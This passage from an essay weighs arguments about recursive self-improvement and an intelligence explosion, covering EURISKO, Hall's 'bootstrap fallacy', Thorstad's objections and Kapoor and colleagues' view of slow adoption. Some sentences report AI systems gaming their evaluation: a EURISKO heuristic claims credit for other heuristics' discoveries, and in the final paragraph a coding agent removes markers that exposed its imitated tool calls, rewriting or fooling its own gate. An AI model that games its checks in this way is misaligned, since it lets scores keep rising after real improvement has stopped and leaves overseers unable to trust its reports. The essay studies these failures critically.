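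EURISKO's record can't settle this, since a program could run out of useful ideas because it lacked either insight or knowledge. Patel and Han recently found that better data had contributed more than better models to progress in pretraining, at least in small models, which slightly supports Hanson's view. But neither side of the debate thought EURISKO had failed because its standards were too strict, and the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries suggests they were too loose.

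### The "bootstrap fallacy"

By the time of that debate, many AI researchers had decided that no program could improve itself without limit. Hall describes this dictum, known as the "bootstrap fallacy", and says its main support was that every attempt for half a century had stalled at a low level. AM and EURISKO were the usual examples because they had come closest to succeeding.

Hall adds two arguments for the dictum. The first is that animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and human learning slows in adulthood. The second is that any program that learns quickly has to favor some kinds of explanation over others, so it is likely to get stuck on problems where those preferences are wrong.

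He still rejects the dictum. Evolution should have stalled at single-celled life for the same reason that AM stalled at odd and even numbers, but it didn't. His best example is the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, forget things and die, but there is no obvious limit to what the community as a whole can learn. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a scientist, they can build a community of such machines.

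This answers the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible in principle, but only if science has no limit, which nobody can know. It doesn't support an unchecked search. Scientists test their ideas against experiments and criticize one another's work, so a community of machines that kept every idea would not be doing science.

Hall also concluded that any takeoff would be slower than people feared, because it would need many AIs at the level of research scientists. One of his reasons was that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well. His claim that a takeoff would need a community of AIs may be sounder, since agents that work alone can get stuck just as people do.

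### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for such extreme growth. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is the claim that Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design little. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, can't establish what happens many generations later. It also isn't obvious that Turing's lead was modest. Both criticisms seem right.

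Thorstad's positive case is more open to dispute. He argues that good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years only by putting in far more money and labor.

The same figures can also support the argument for an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort over 43 years is about 7% a year, while the number of transistors grew by about 41% a year. If the chips had been able to do the research, and research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors, it would have grown several times as fast as was needed to sustain that pace, and progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include this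 difficulty.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding and other tasks in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Part of that result comes from the scale. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead a hundred times as much. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already conceded that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. An explosion depends on how much more research a system gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

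Thorstad argues that the steps that can't speed up limit the whole process, and this point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A system might redesign the process to avoid the slow steps, as people have done with many algorithms, and even a single tenfold speed-up would be dramatic. But a one-time speed-up doesn't compound. To keep accelerating, the system would have to remove one bottleneck after another, including some that involve factories, power stations and slow experiments.

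Thorstad goes too far in thinking that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His objections are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, as Chalmers accepts it will, but they don't establish that it will slow before machines are far more capable than people. The rough 2026 estimates of feedback in AI research are also too close to the threshold, and too uncertain, to dismiss acceleration on general grounds.

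### Fast progress with slow effects

Even if capability accelerated without limit, its effects on the world might not. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organizations will set the pace of that change. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

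Medicine is one of their examples. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They think many skeptics stop there, when they should go on to ask how to make drug testing faster and better.

This position is compatible with an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which doesn't need a regulator's approval to try a new training method. It matters more for revenue, chips and electricity, which depend on the outside world. If customers adopt AI slowly, the feedback through money will be weaker.

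Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they argue that most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The agents predate the strongest models of November 2026, so the result may already be outdated. If the gap persists, it is a problem of selection. A system can accelerate at writing faster code, where a test can confirm each gain, and still make little progress in choosing which research questions are worth asking.

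### Four combinations

A self-modifying system may or may not have effective selection, and its feedback may be damped, so that each change leads to less than the one before, or amplifying, so that it leads to more. These can vary separately:

| | Damped feedback | Amplifying feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchecked search** | Ideas die out or repeat, as when copies of Claude ended up trading emoji | Candidates or code multiply until computing power runs out, while capability drifts or falls, as when AM chose its tasks at random |
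| **Selected search** | Real improvements that get smaller or take longer to find, as in AM's normal runs | Better designs arrive faster and faster, as in Good's argument |

"Runaway free association" belongs in the top right and an intelligence explosion in the bottom right. Both could involve rapidly increasing activity, so counting candidates or lines of code won't distinguish them. People would have to test the system on tasks it can't influence, and measure whether equal gains take less and less time without extra labor or computing power.

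A system could also move from the bottom right to the top right if it became capable enough to rewrite or fool its own gate, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers that exposed its imitated tool calls. The system's scores could then keep rising after the real improvement had stopped.
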